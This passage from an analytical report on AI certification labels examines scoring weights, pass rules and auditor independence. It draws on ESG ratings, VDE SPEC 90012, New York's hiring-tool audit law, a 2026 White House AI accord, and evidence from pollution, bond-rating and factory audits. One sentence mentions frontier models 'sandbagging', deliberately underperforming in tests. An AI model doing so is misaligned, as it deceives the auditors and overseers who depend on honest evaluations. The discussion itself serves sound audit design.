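An area in which everyone does well also distorts the threshold. If every applicant scores 95 for security, security no longer helps separate good systems from bad ones, but it still raises every overall score. Applicants then need an average of only 72 in the other three areas to reach 80 overall.

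Auditors of management systems usually classify each failure, or non-conformity, as major or minor instead of giving scores. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a major non-conformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and the certification body must verify that the client has corrected it before granting a certificate. For a minor one, the body need only accept the client's plan for correcting it. A major non-conformity therefore works like a veto, while a minor one has very little weight. If Fennick had skipped the bias test after its last update, one auditor might call this a missed deadline and another a breakdown in risk control, but only the second finding would delay the certificate.

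The time an auditor spends on each area matters too, because a failure that nobody finds doesn't lower the applicant's score. Suppose an auditor spends six days on security and finds 90% of the failures there, but spends half a day on fair treatment and finds 30%. A failure on fair treatment is only a third as likely to lower the score, even if the stated weights are equal. A buyer who cannot get the weights could at least ask how many days the auditor spent on each area.

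Auditors' discretion matters most where a criterion allows partial marks. If auditors can give anything from 0 to 10 for "adequate human oversight" and nobody has defined what earns a 5, a generous auditor can add as many points to the total score as a change in the weights would.

### Why ratings of the same company disagree

Research on ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance gives some idea of how much weights matter compared with measurement. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six rating agencies' scores for the same 924 companies and found correlations between pairs of agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. Different agencies' credit ratings have a correlation of about 0.99.

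The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices, and used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave to each category. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies judge the same category with different indicators, such as staff turnover or lawsuits for labour practices | 56% |
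| Scope | Agencies include different categories, such as lobbying | 38% |
| Weight | Agencies give the same categories different importance | 6% |

Weights contributed little to the differences between ratings, even though the agencies disagreed strongly about them. KLD and Moody's ESG, for example, shared none of their three most heavily weighted categories. But the agencies' measurements differed even on plain facts. The correlation between agencies was only 0.59 on whether a company's chair and chief executive were different people. On lobbying, two agencies tended to reach opposite conclusions.

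Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that scored well in one of an agency's categories tended to score well in that agency's other categories. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The same could happen in an AI audit if an auditor impressed by Fennick's security gave it the benefit of the doubt on fairness. Having different people score each area, without seeing one another's results, would reduce the risk.

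The split between scope and measurement depends partly on how the researchers defined the categories. If they had compared only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap and attributed all the disagreement to scope. But a different set of categories, taken from an accounting standards board, gave consistent results, and so did data from another year.

Weights can be important for certification despite the 6% figure, which is an average over hundreds of companies and concerns scores rather than passes and refusals. When a company does about equally well in every category, changing the weights hardly affects its score, and the rater effect makes such even results more common. System B is the extreme case. But when a system has uneven results and is near the threshold, as A is, the weights can decide whether it passes.

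Even for A, the choice of test can matter more than the weighting. Fennick's tool passed a comparison of shortlisting rates and failed a comparison of interview rates on the same invented records. If a different test raised A's fair treatment score from 40 to 70, A would pass with criteria weighted equally (88.3), with areas weighted equally (86.25) and with a minimum of 60 in every area. A buyer can learn little from published weights unless the scheme also publishes how auditors arrive at the scores.

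### Letter grades for AI

VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, has published a detailed scoring method for AI. VDE (2022) took the idea from the A to G energy labels on household appliances. The method is set out in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), also known as VDE SPEC 90012. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, the four levels at which the method describes a system.

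Fairness, for example, is a value. One of its criteria is "assuring fairness during development", and one indicator for that criterion is whether the developer has metrics for tracking fairness. The observables are the possible answers. A developer with no metrics gets a G, and one with a single metric gets an E. To get an A, a developer needs several well-documented metrics that are open to the public and were developed with the people affected.

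To combine the grades, an assessor converts A to 0, B to 1 and so on up to 6 for G, averages the indicators within each criterion and rounds the result. The assessor then does the same for the criteria within each value. In the document's example, an A and a B average 0.5, which rounds to 1 and gives a B. Each of the five values (transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability) keeps its own grade. This avoids the problem with System A, because a good grade for privacy can't hide a poor one for fairness.

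The averaging has exceptions. A G on a "negative anchor" indicator gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a "positive anchor" indicator gives it an A. If a system uses several datasets that earn different grades on an indicator, the worst grade counts. Assessors can also skip certain indicators that do not apply, which gives the remaining ones more weight.

Trade-offs are possible again at the level of values, where there are no vetoes and all criteria count equally. Fairness has three criteria, and only the first is mainly about bias. The others cover working conditions in the supply chain and ecological sustainability. The table shows the method applied to two invented hiring tools.

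| | Fairness during development | Working and supply chain conditions | Ecological sustainability | Grade for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer did nothing about bias | G (6) | A (0) | A (0) | C (2) |
| Developer did everything about bias | A (0) | G (6) | G (6) | E (4) |

A job candidate would reasonably expect the tool graded C to treat people more fairly than the one graded E. Working conditions and energy use matter, but a buyer cannot tell from a single letter which of these concerns determined the grade.

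The indicators have hidden weights too. The criterion on fairness during development has seven indicators, and the one on working conditions has two. If all the indicators apply, monitoring suppliers' working conditions counts for a sixth of the fairness grade, while analysing the data for harmful bias counts for one twenty-first.

To earn an A on the fairness metrics observable, a developer must have the right metrics and publish them, but the metrics need not show any particular result. Much of VDE SPEC 90012 measures how carefully developers work, so a buyer who wants to know how a system treats people also needs test results.

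Anyone can find these weaknesses because VDE publishes the whole method for free. The document sets no minimum grades and leaves buyers and public authorities to set their own. An employer could, for example, require at least a B for the criterion on fairness during development and ignore the overall fairness grade.

A newer German standard does have a pass rule. OECD's catalogue entry *MISSION KI* describes a voluntary standard from November 2025 for AI systems below the EU's high-risk threshold, which would exclude Fennick's hiring tool. The standard draws on VDE SPEC 90012 but uses six values and grades from A to D. VDE developed it with partners including PwC Germany and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). VDE still lists the older VDE SPEC 90012 alongside it.

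Under the new standard, an organisation first works out how much protection each requirement needs in the system's intended use. A high need requires an A rating, and lower needs require lower ratings. For a system that balances loads on a power grid, transparency matters a lot and non-discrimination matters little, while reliability matters for every system. This is more sensible than weighting fairness the same for a power grid as for a shop's recommendation system.

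The organisation normally carries out the assessment itself, and outside validation is optional. A company that rates its need for non-discrimination as low therefore faces an easier test, so a buyer should check the stated protection needs before looking at the grades. The OECD entry gives two versions of the pass rule. In one, each criterion must reach its required grade, and in the other, each value must. The difference matters because the value of non-discrimination includes both avoiding unjustified bias and making a system accessible. If only the value has to reach the required grade, good accessibility might make up for some bias.

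### The least a scheme should publish

Berg and colleagues could estimate the ESG agencies' weights because they had the scores for hundreds of companies. Their estimates reproduced between 79% and 99% of the variation in the agencies' ratings. Nobody can do this for a label that shows only a pass, so the scheme owner has to publish:

- the weight of each area and criterion, including the weights that result from counting criteria
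- the pass rule, with every threshold, minimum and veto, and the treatment of rounding and skipped criteria
- the measurement rules, including the data and calculation behind each score, what earns partial marks and what makes a non-conformity major
- the reasons for the weights, including who chose them and which harms they had in mind
- a sensitivity test showing how many past results would change under other reasonable weights

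These details need not go on the label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, some interviewees misread the weights and the overall score on a prototype label. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* reports that participants suggested an explanatory back side or an interactive version. A link to the full calculation would serve the few people who want to check it.

For the sensitivity test, the foundation behind Fennick's label could recalculate the results of all its past applicants, including those it refused, with equal weights for all criteria, with equal weights for all areas, and perhaps with double the weight for fair treatment. If two of 100 results changed, buyers could stop worrying about the weights and examine the measurements more closely. If 30 changed, the foundation would need a very good reason for its weights, or a rule that depends less on them, such as a minimum score in every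 area. It should repeat the test with slightly different scores, because an applicant like System B can pass under every weighting and still fail if an auditor marks it one point lower.

Published weights help applicants collect the easiest points, and a scheme owner might object to publishing them for that reason. But secrecy would protect the weights no better than it protects the criteria. Vetoes and minimums are a better defence because an applicant that triggers a veto or misses a minimum cannot make up for it with easy points elsewhere.

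Schemes can also be open about their weights without all using the same ones. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. AI schemes have the same reason to keep experimenting. If they publish each system's score in every area, an employer who cares most about bias can reweight the scores and see whether Fennick's tool would still pass.

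## Checking the auditor's ties to the certified organisation

If a scheme publishes every weight and score, an employer can redo the calculation behind Fennick's label. But the employer can't tell from the published scores whether the auditor scored Fennick accurately or generously. The employer therefore also needs to know what the auditor stands to gain or lose from Fennick, and how much control Fennick had over the audit.

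### How a tie raises the false-pass rate

A non-compliant tool fails an audit only if the auditor finds the problem and then reports it. Let d be the chance that the auditor finds it, and r the chance that an auditor who has found it reports it. If each non-compliant tool has one such problem, the false-pass rate is

f = 1 − d·r

An auditor who finds 95% of problems and reports all of them has a false-pass rate of 0.05, as in the first row of the earlier table of 1,000 applicants. If that auditor withheld one in five of the problems they found to avoid losing clients, r would fall to 0.8 and f would rise to 0.24. The label would then go to 96 of the 400 non-compliant applicants instead of 20.

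Fees and shares mainly lower r, because they give the auditor a reason to keep quiet. Control over the scope mainly lowers d, because auditors do not find problems in what they don't examine. Even an entirely honest auditor can therefore award false passes if Fennick decided what to show.

### Seven ties to ask about

| Tie | Question to ask | Document that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | What share of the auditor's income comes from the applicant and its group? | The auditor's conflict-of-interest statement and accounts |
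| Equity | Does the audit firm or anyone on the team own shares or options in the applicant? | Signed declarations of interest |
| Earlier consulting | Did the auditor, or a sister company, help to build the system or its controls? | A list of past contracts between the two groups |
| Staff moves | Who has worked for the other side, and when did they leave? | Team members' CVs and the cooling-off policy |
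| Choice of auditor | Who picked the auditor, and had another one already refused? | The scheme rules and the application form |
| Scope | Who decided what to leave out? | The audit contract and plan, with earlier drafts |
| Publication | Who can delay, edit or stop the report? | The confidentiality clause in the contract |

Most of these documents are private. A large customer can ask Fennick for them before buying, but a job candidate has no such leverage. A scheme owner could make auditors sign a declaration on all seven ties and could publish it with the certificate.

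The audit fee alone can understate how much a certification body depends on a client. Suppose the body earns £2 million a year and charges Fennick £30,000 for an audit, which is 1.5% of its income and easy to do without. If Fennick's parent company also buys £270,000 of security certificates and training from it, the group provides 15% of its income, and refusing Fennick puts all of that at risk. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, other fields typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Even when a client provides a small share of the whole firm's income, part of the firm may depend on it, for example if the manager in charge of AI audits has only three clients.

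If Fennick pays only for a pass, the auditor loses the whole £30,000 by refusing certification. A fee due whatever the result removes that incentive, but an auditor who refuses still loses the surveillance audits and recertification work that would have followed.

If an auditor holds equity, the employer should ask how much money is at stake. Suppose Fennick is listed on a stock exchange and its shares would fall by a fifth if it failed the audit. An auditor with £50,000 of those shares would lose £10,000, while one with £50,000 in a fund with 0.2% of its money in Fennick would lose £20. A rule that treated both holdings alike would exclude many people for no benefit.

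Earlier consulting can lower both d and r. Consultants who designed Fennick's bias test and later audited it would have to criticise their own work, and might lose further consulting contracts by doing so. They would also be likely to repeat any oversight in their design, such as failing to compare interview rates.

An auditor who hopes for a job at Fennick has a reason to be lenient, and one who used to work there may trust old colleagues too readily. But former employees also know which records are unreliable and which shortcuts the engineers take, so banning them all from the audit would exclude some of the people best able to find problems.

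Letting an organisation choose its auditor can produce false passes even when every auditor is strict. If Fennick could apply to four certification bodies in turn, each with a false-pass rate of 0.05, a non-compliant tool would have a 19% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95⁴, assuming their mistakes are independent). The buyer would see only the successful application. Earlier refusals are harder to hide when certification bodies ask about them on the application form.

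The scope of a voluntary audit needs particular attention because no law fixes it. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) noted that Japan had no statutory audit specifically for AI. It argued that in a voluntary audit the auditor has to plan the objective, scope and timing, and that everyone concerned has to share an understanding of the audit's purpose. Three of the paper's six authors worked for the accounting firm Deloitte, but the advice would hold for any auditor. If Fennick writes the scope instead, it can limit the audit to shortlisting, and an auditor who notices a gap in interview rates will have no mandate to investigate it. An employer can check for this by comparing the first draft of the scope with the final one.

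Applicants that control publication can hide refusals. If five of ten applicants fail and keep their results secret, the public sees only five audits, all of them passes. A separate right to correct mistakes in a draft report is reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving companies that right at fixed points in the audit and recording their objections along with the auditor's response.

### What the existing rules forbid

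The ISO/IEC standards for certification bodies rely mostly on those bodies to manage their own conflicts of interest, and accreditation bodies check that they do. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, on management systems, treats client income as a potential threat to impartiality but does not cap the share that one client may contribute. A certification body must identify its conflicts, document how it deals with them and refuse certification if a relationship poses an unacceptable threat.

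The standard is much stricter about consulting. A certification body may not offer management system consultancy at all. People who have advised a client on its management system may not take part in certifying it, and the recognised safeguard is to wait at least two years. ISO/IEC 17065:2012, which covers products, also forbids certification bodies from designing, making or distributing the products they certify, and from consulting for their clients.

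Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to assess high-risk AI, to be independent of the provider they assess, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Their senior managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything that could conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. The general template for EU product laws, adopted in 2008, expressly bars bodies from linking assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments, but Article 31 does not.

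New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to examine an automated hiring tool for bias within the year before an employer uses it. The city's rules define such an auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment", and then exclude anyone who:

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- has an employment relationship during the audit with the tool's vendor or with an employer that wants to use it
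- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit

The table shows how the three sets of rules treat the main ties.

| Tie | ISO/IEC standards | EU AI Act, Article 31 | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit fees from the client | Allowed, but the body must manage the risk | Allowed, with no cap | Allowed, with no cap |
| Equity | The body must manage the risk | Barred by the general duty of independence | Barred during the audit if direct, or if indirect and material |
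| Consulting | Barred for the body, with a usual two-year wait for individuals | Barred where it could affect independence | Barred if it involved the tool itself |
| Former employees of the client | No general waiting period | No fixed waiting period | Free to audit once they leave, unless they worked on or with the tool |

New York's definition permanently excludes anyone whose work involved the tool, but it excludes the company's other employees and its shareholders only while they hold the job or the shares. An engineer who helped to build Fennick's first prototype ten years ago could never audit that tool. Fennick's finance director, however, could resign on Friday, sell any shares and start auditing the tool on Monday, provided the job had never involved it. None of the three sets of rules stops the applicant from choosing its own auditor, though the EU limits the choice to bodies that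 a member state has approved.

### What happened under the New York law

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers that use a covered tool must publish a summary of the audit on their websites. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. These low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software counts as a covered tool, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

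For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who had worked with the law or studied it. They found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, even with the law's definition in force. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The interviewees blamed part of the law's failure on its definition of "automated employment decision tool", which was so narrow that most companies considered themselves exempt. This fits the Center for Democracy and Technology's view of the law.

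In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

These reviews mostly concern audits that never took place, so they show little about whether the independence rules kept biased auditors out. They do show that such rules have little effect if a company can decide it needs no audit and the regulator rarely checks. A voluntary label avoids the first problem because a product can't get the label without an audit, but the scheme owner still has to enforce its rules on auditors.

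### Safeguards for a field with few auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* covers the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, where independence is harder to achieve because few people have the necessary skills. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that public registers list their affiliations and holdings. Lead auditors should own no direct equity in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they own. Audit firms should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

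The usual limits on fees may not work in such a small industry. A firm that audited six developers for equal fees and did no other work would get 17% of its income from each, above both common benchmarks. To stay at 10%, it would need ten equal clients or other work. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that a higher threshold may be necessary but does not propose one. If a higher share were allowed, publishing the actual share would be even more important.

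Its second safeguard is standard contract terms for access, independence and reporting, which would give a developer less to gain from looking for a lenient auditor. Developers and evaluators now usually negotiate confidential contracts case by case, and sometimes even the evaluator's name stays secret. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and says that payment should not depend on the results.

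Cooling-off periods would apply to people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, *Frontier AI Auditing* would let a recent employee of the developer work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, under a lead auditor without that tie. The paper acknowledges that the lead auditor could end up leading in name only while the subcontractor does the real work. It suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

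Auditors should also define their own metrics and decide what counts as success or failure. This protects d. If Fennick could choose the metric, it would choose the comparison of shortlisting rates, which it passes, and a scrupulous auditor would truthfully report a pass. An auditor who was free to choose the metrics could add the comparison of interview rates. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors be able to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

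If auditors use that freedom to choose different metrics, two labelled tools may have passed different tests, and an auditor who wants to please a client can choose an easy test. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore combines this freedom with predefined criteria, and suggests that auditors register their questions, metrics and pass marks before they see any results. For a label like Fennick's, the scheme could require a minimum set of tests and let the auditor add more.

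Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may benefit if such audits become common. Several of the safeguards would still restrict those organisations. The paper says that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and calls for progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that don't make auditors directly dependent on the company they audit.

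### The White House accord

American policy still lets AI developers hire their own auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord awards no label, but it promises outside audits of some of the most widely used AI, and anyone who relies on those audits will also need to ask about the auditors' ties to the companies.

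The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises them:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
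3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The third layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Since each company designs its own controls, the auditor could confirm that weak controls work as the company intended. This would be the means-ends decoupling described earlier, in which a company meets the criteria without achieving their purpose.

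On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and none of the dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish.

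Under the deadlines, each company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would use. An auditor hired that early could push for stricter standards, but would then be helping to write the criteria for its own audit. The auditor's job has also become less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The accord's third layer requires an independent assessment of whether the monitoring works, which the auditor cannot provide if it does some of the monitoring itself.

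Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting work, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if the rules required accreditation or excluded less established competitors.

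*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor on Federal News Network, also calls for rules and is open about the commercial motive. It argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who would otherwise be undercut by cheaper, careless ones. This motive is a good reason to be cautious about the remedies these auditors propose, but it doesn't weaken their criticism, because the third layer does use the word "independent" without explaining it.

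Even if the accord is a first step, as its supporters could argue, the companies could have promised to publish their auditors' names, fees and other ties. They could have done this without excluding any auditors, whereas a strict definition adopted in September might have ruled out most of the people able to test frontier models. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

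### Competence, access and working closely with developers

An auditor can have no ties to Fennick and still be ineffective. A retired judge who knows no statistics would be independent but would probably miss a biased ranking model. A skilled statistician would probably miss it too if Fennick shared only a summary of its own tests.

Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine evidence, controls and governance. Few people have both kinds of expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that specialist firms work together under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. Desai gives the example of AICPA, the American accountants' association, and the AI certification company AIUC, which together combine an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical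 tests of its AI agents.

An auditor's access depends on the contract or the law. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews among the things an auditor may need. It also proposes four assurance levels, which rise as auditors see more and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the best current practice reaches only the first. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body that assesses a system's technical documentation gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand access to the model only when other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

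Auditors who work closely with the developer can gain more knowledge of the system and better access to it. Fennick's engineers know which data they cleaned by hand, which version is about to change and where the tool gives strange results. An outsider might need weeks to discover that the tool penalises career breaks, while an engineer could point to the relevant setting in a minute. Auditors of frontier models may also need the developer's help to find out whether a model is "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming in a test.

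The formula for the false-pass rate shows when this closeness is worth the risk. The values of d and r below are invented. The last column again assumes that 60% of applicants comply and that 90% of the compliant applicants pass.

| Auditor | Finds the problem (d) | Reports it (r) | False-pass rate (f) | Chance that a labelled system complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with little access | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 73% |
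| Close to the developer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 83% |
| Close, with safeguards | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.145 | 90% |

The close auditor does better than the distant one as long as r stays above 0.56 (0.5/0.9). This comparison overrates close auditors if they leave out the worst problems, which would cost the developer most. An auditor who reports nine small faults and suppresses one serious one has an r of 0.9 but may still have done more harm than good.

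An auditor's need for access can tie it to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may feel that continued access depends on favourable findings, and this applies even to a non-profit evaluator that takes no money from the developer. If Fennick could deny a critical auditor access next year, the auditor would have a reason to soften this year's report. A contract can reduce the pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed period whatever the auditor finds.

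Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors must discuss their findings with the client but must not suggest solutions. Fennick's auditor could explain that the tool fails the comparison of shortlisting rates and show the engineers the calculation. But if the auditor then helped them redesign the ranking model, the auditor would be reviewing its own work in next year's audit.

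## Evidence on who pays the auditor and what reduces bias

The strongest evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from outside AI, from pollution tests, bond ratings and factory inspections. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) observes that the audited organisation pays for most third-party audits of algorithms, which leaves researchers few other arrangements to compare. Outsiders also struggle to judge these audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) studied the audit reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms, but it had only the non-confidential versions and could not check whether the auditors had done what they described. To measure an auditor's leniency, somebody has to test the same thing again independently, as researchers did in the Indian state of Gujarat.

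### The pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

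Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. Of the 473 plants in the study, 233 came under the new system by random selection and 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
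2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

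Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but only about 56% of the re-check readings were. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the re-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings for these particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have often made up a figure low enough to pass the plant without looking suspicious.

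The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Expressed as a false-pass rate, this is a fall from roughly 65% of non-compliant readings to 14%. (These two rates are newly calculated from the published estimates, and assume that auditors never failed a compliant reading.)

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the new one. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore does not explain the improvement.

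About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants without separating the two. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

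The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. Honest audits of AI systems would probably also change little if the scheme owner let companies keep the label after a bad result.

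### Why the reform is hard to take apart

The plants received all parts of the reform together, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some of them would probably not work alone. At the old price, a randomly assigned auditor could not have afforded to take all the measurements. Higher pay without re-checks would have let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the re-checks.

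The evidence for a separate effect is strongest for the accuracy bonus. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling throughout the first year. However, something else could have changed at the same time, and auditors at these plants had reported more pollution from the start, before there was any bonus. The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at a plant under the old system became more accurate at other such plants, presumably because they realised they could be re-checked again.

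Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

Gujarat changed its system in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. The national rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that companies assign, without explaining how this fits with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in who has authority over what.

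### When only the payer changes

The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, four years after its rival Moody's had done so (Jiang and colleagues, research summary). *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, but only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

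Comparing two ratings of the same bond rules out the possibility that S&P rated better companies after 1974. But a higher rating can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that an agency gets more private information when it has a contract with the issuer. It finds that the more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher profits, and that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them.

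How well ratings predict default is a better test of accuracy than how high they are, so the 2014 paper weakens the case against issuer fees. It would fully answer Jiang and colleagues only if private information also mattered most for the bonds with the greatest conflict of interest. A fee from the audited organisation may both help the auditor find problems and make the auditor less willing to report them.

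Having users pay instead can create another bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports research finding that investor-paid ratings were likely to favour the paying investors' wishes, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors could counteract this. An employer that pays for an audit after buying Fennick's tool might also prefer not to hear that the tool discriminates.

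Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often hire auditors to check working conditions there. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan only weeks before a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined what affects such audits, using 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. It compared different audits of the same factory and adjusted for factors including the size of the audit team and the number of earlier audits. On average, an audit recorded 6.5 violations.

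| What differed between audits | Violations recorded per audit |
|---|---|
| The factory or an agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |

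By these estimates, four or five extra training courses would offset the effect of having the factory pay the auditor. Training in auditing seems to have mattered more than general education, since teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not find significantly more violations.

Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, Short and colleagues had no re-checks, so they could not tell whether the auditors who recorded more violations were also more accurate. But buyers nearly always decided who paid, and interviews gave no sign that they based that decision on how many violations a factory had. Differences between good and bad factories therefore probably don't fully explain the payment result. The gender result may not carry over to AI. It may have arisen because the factories' mostly female workers spoke more openly to women, and an auditor who compares shortlisting rates in Fennick's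 records does not depend on such conversations.

### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

In the factory audits, who paid the auditor made a difference of only about 8%, far smaller than the effect of the whole reform in Gujarat. One reason may be that plants in Gujarat also chose their auditors, whereas factories seem to have chosen theirs in only a small share of the supplier audits.

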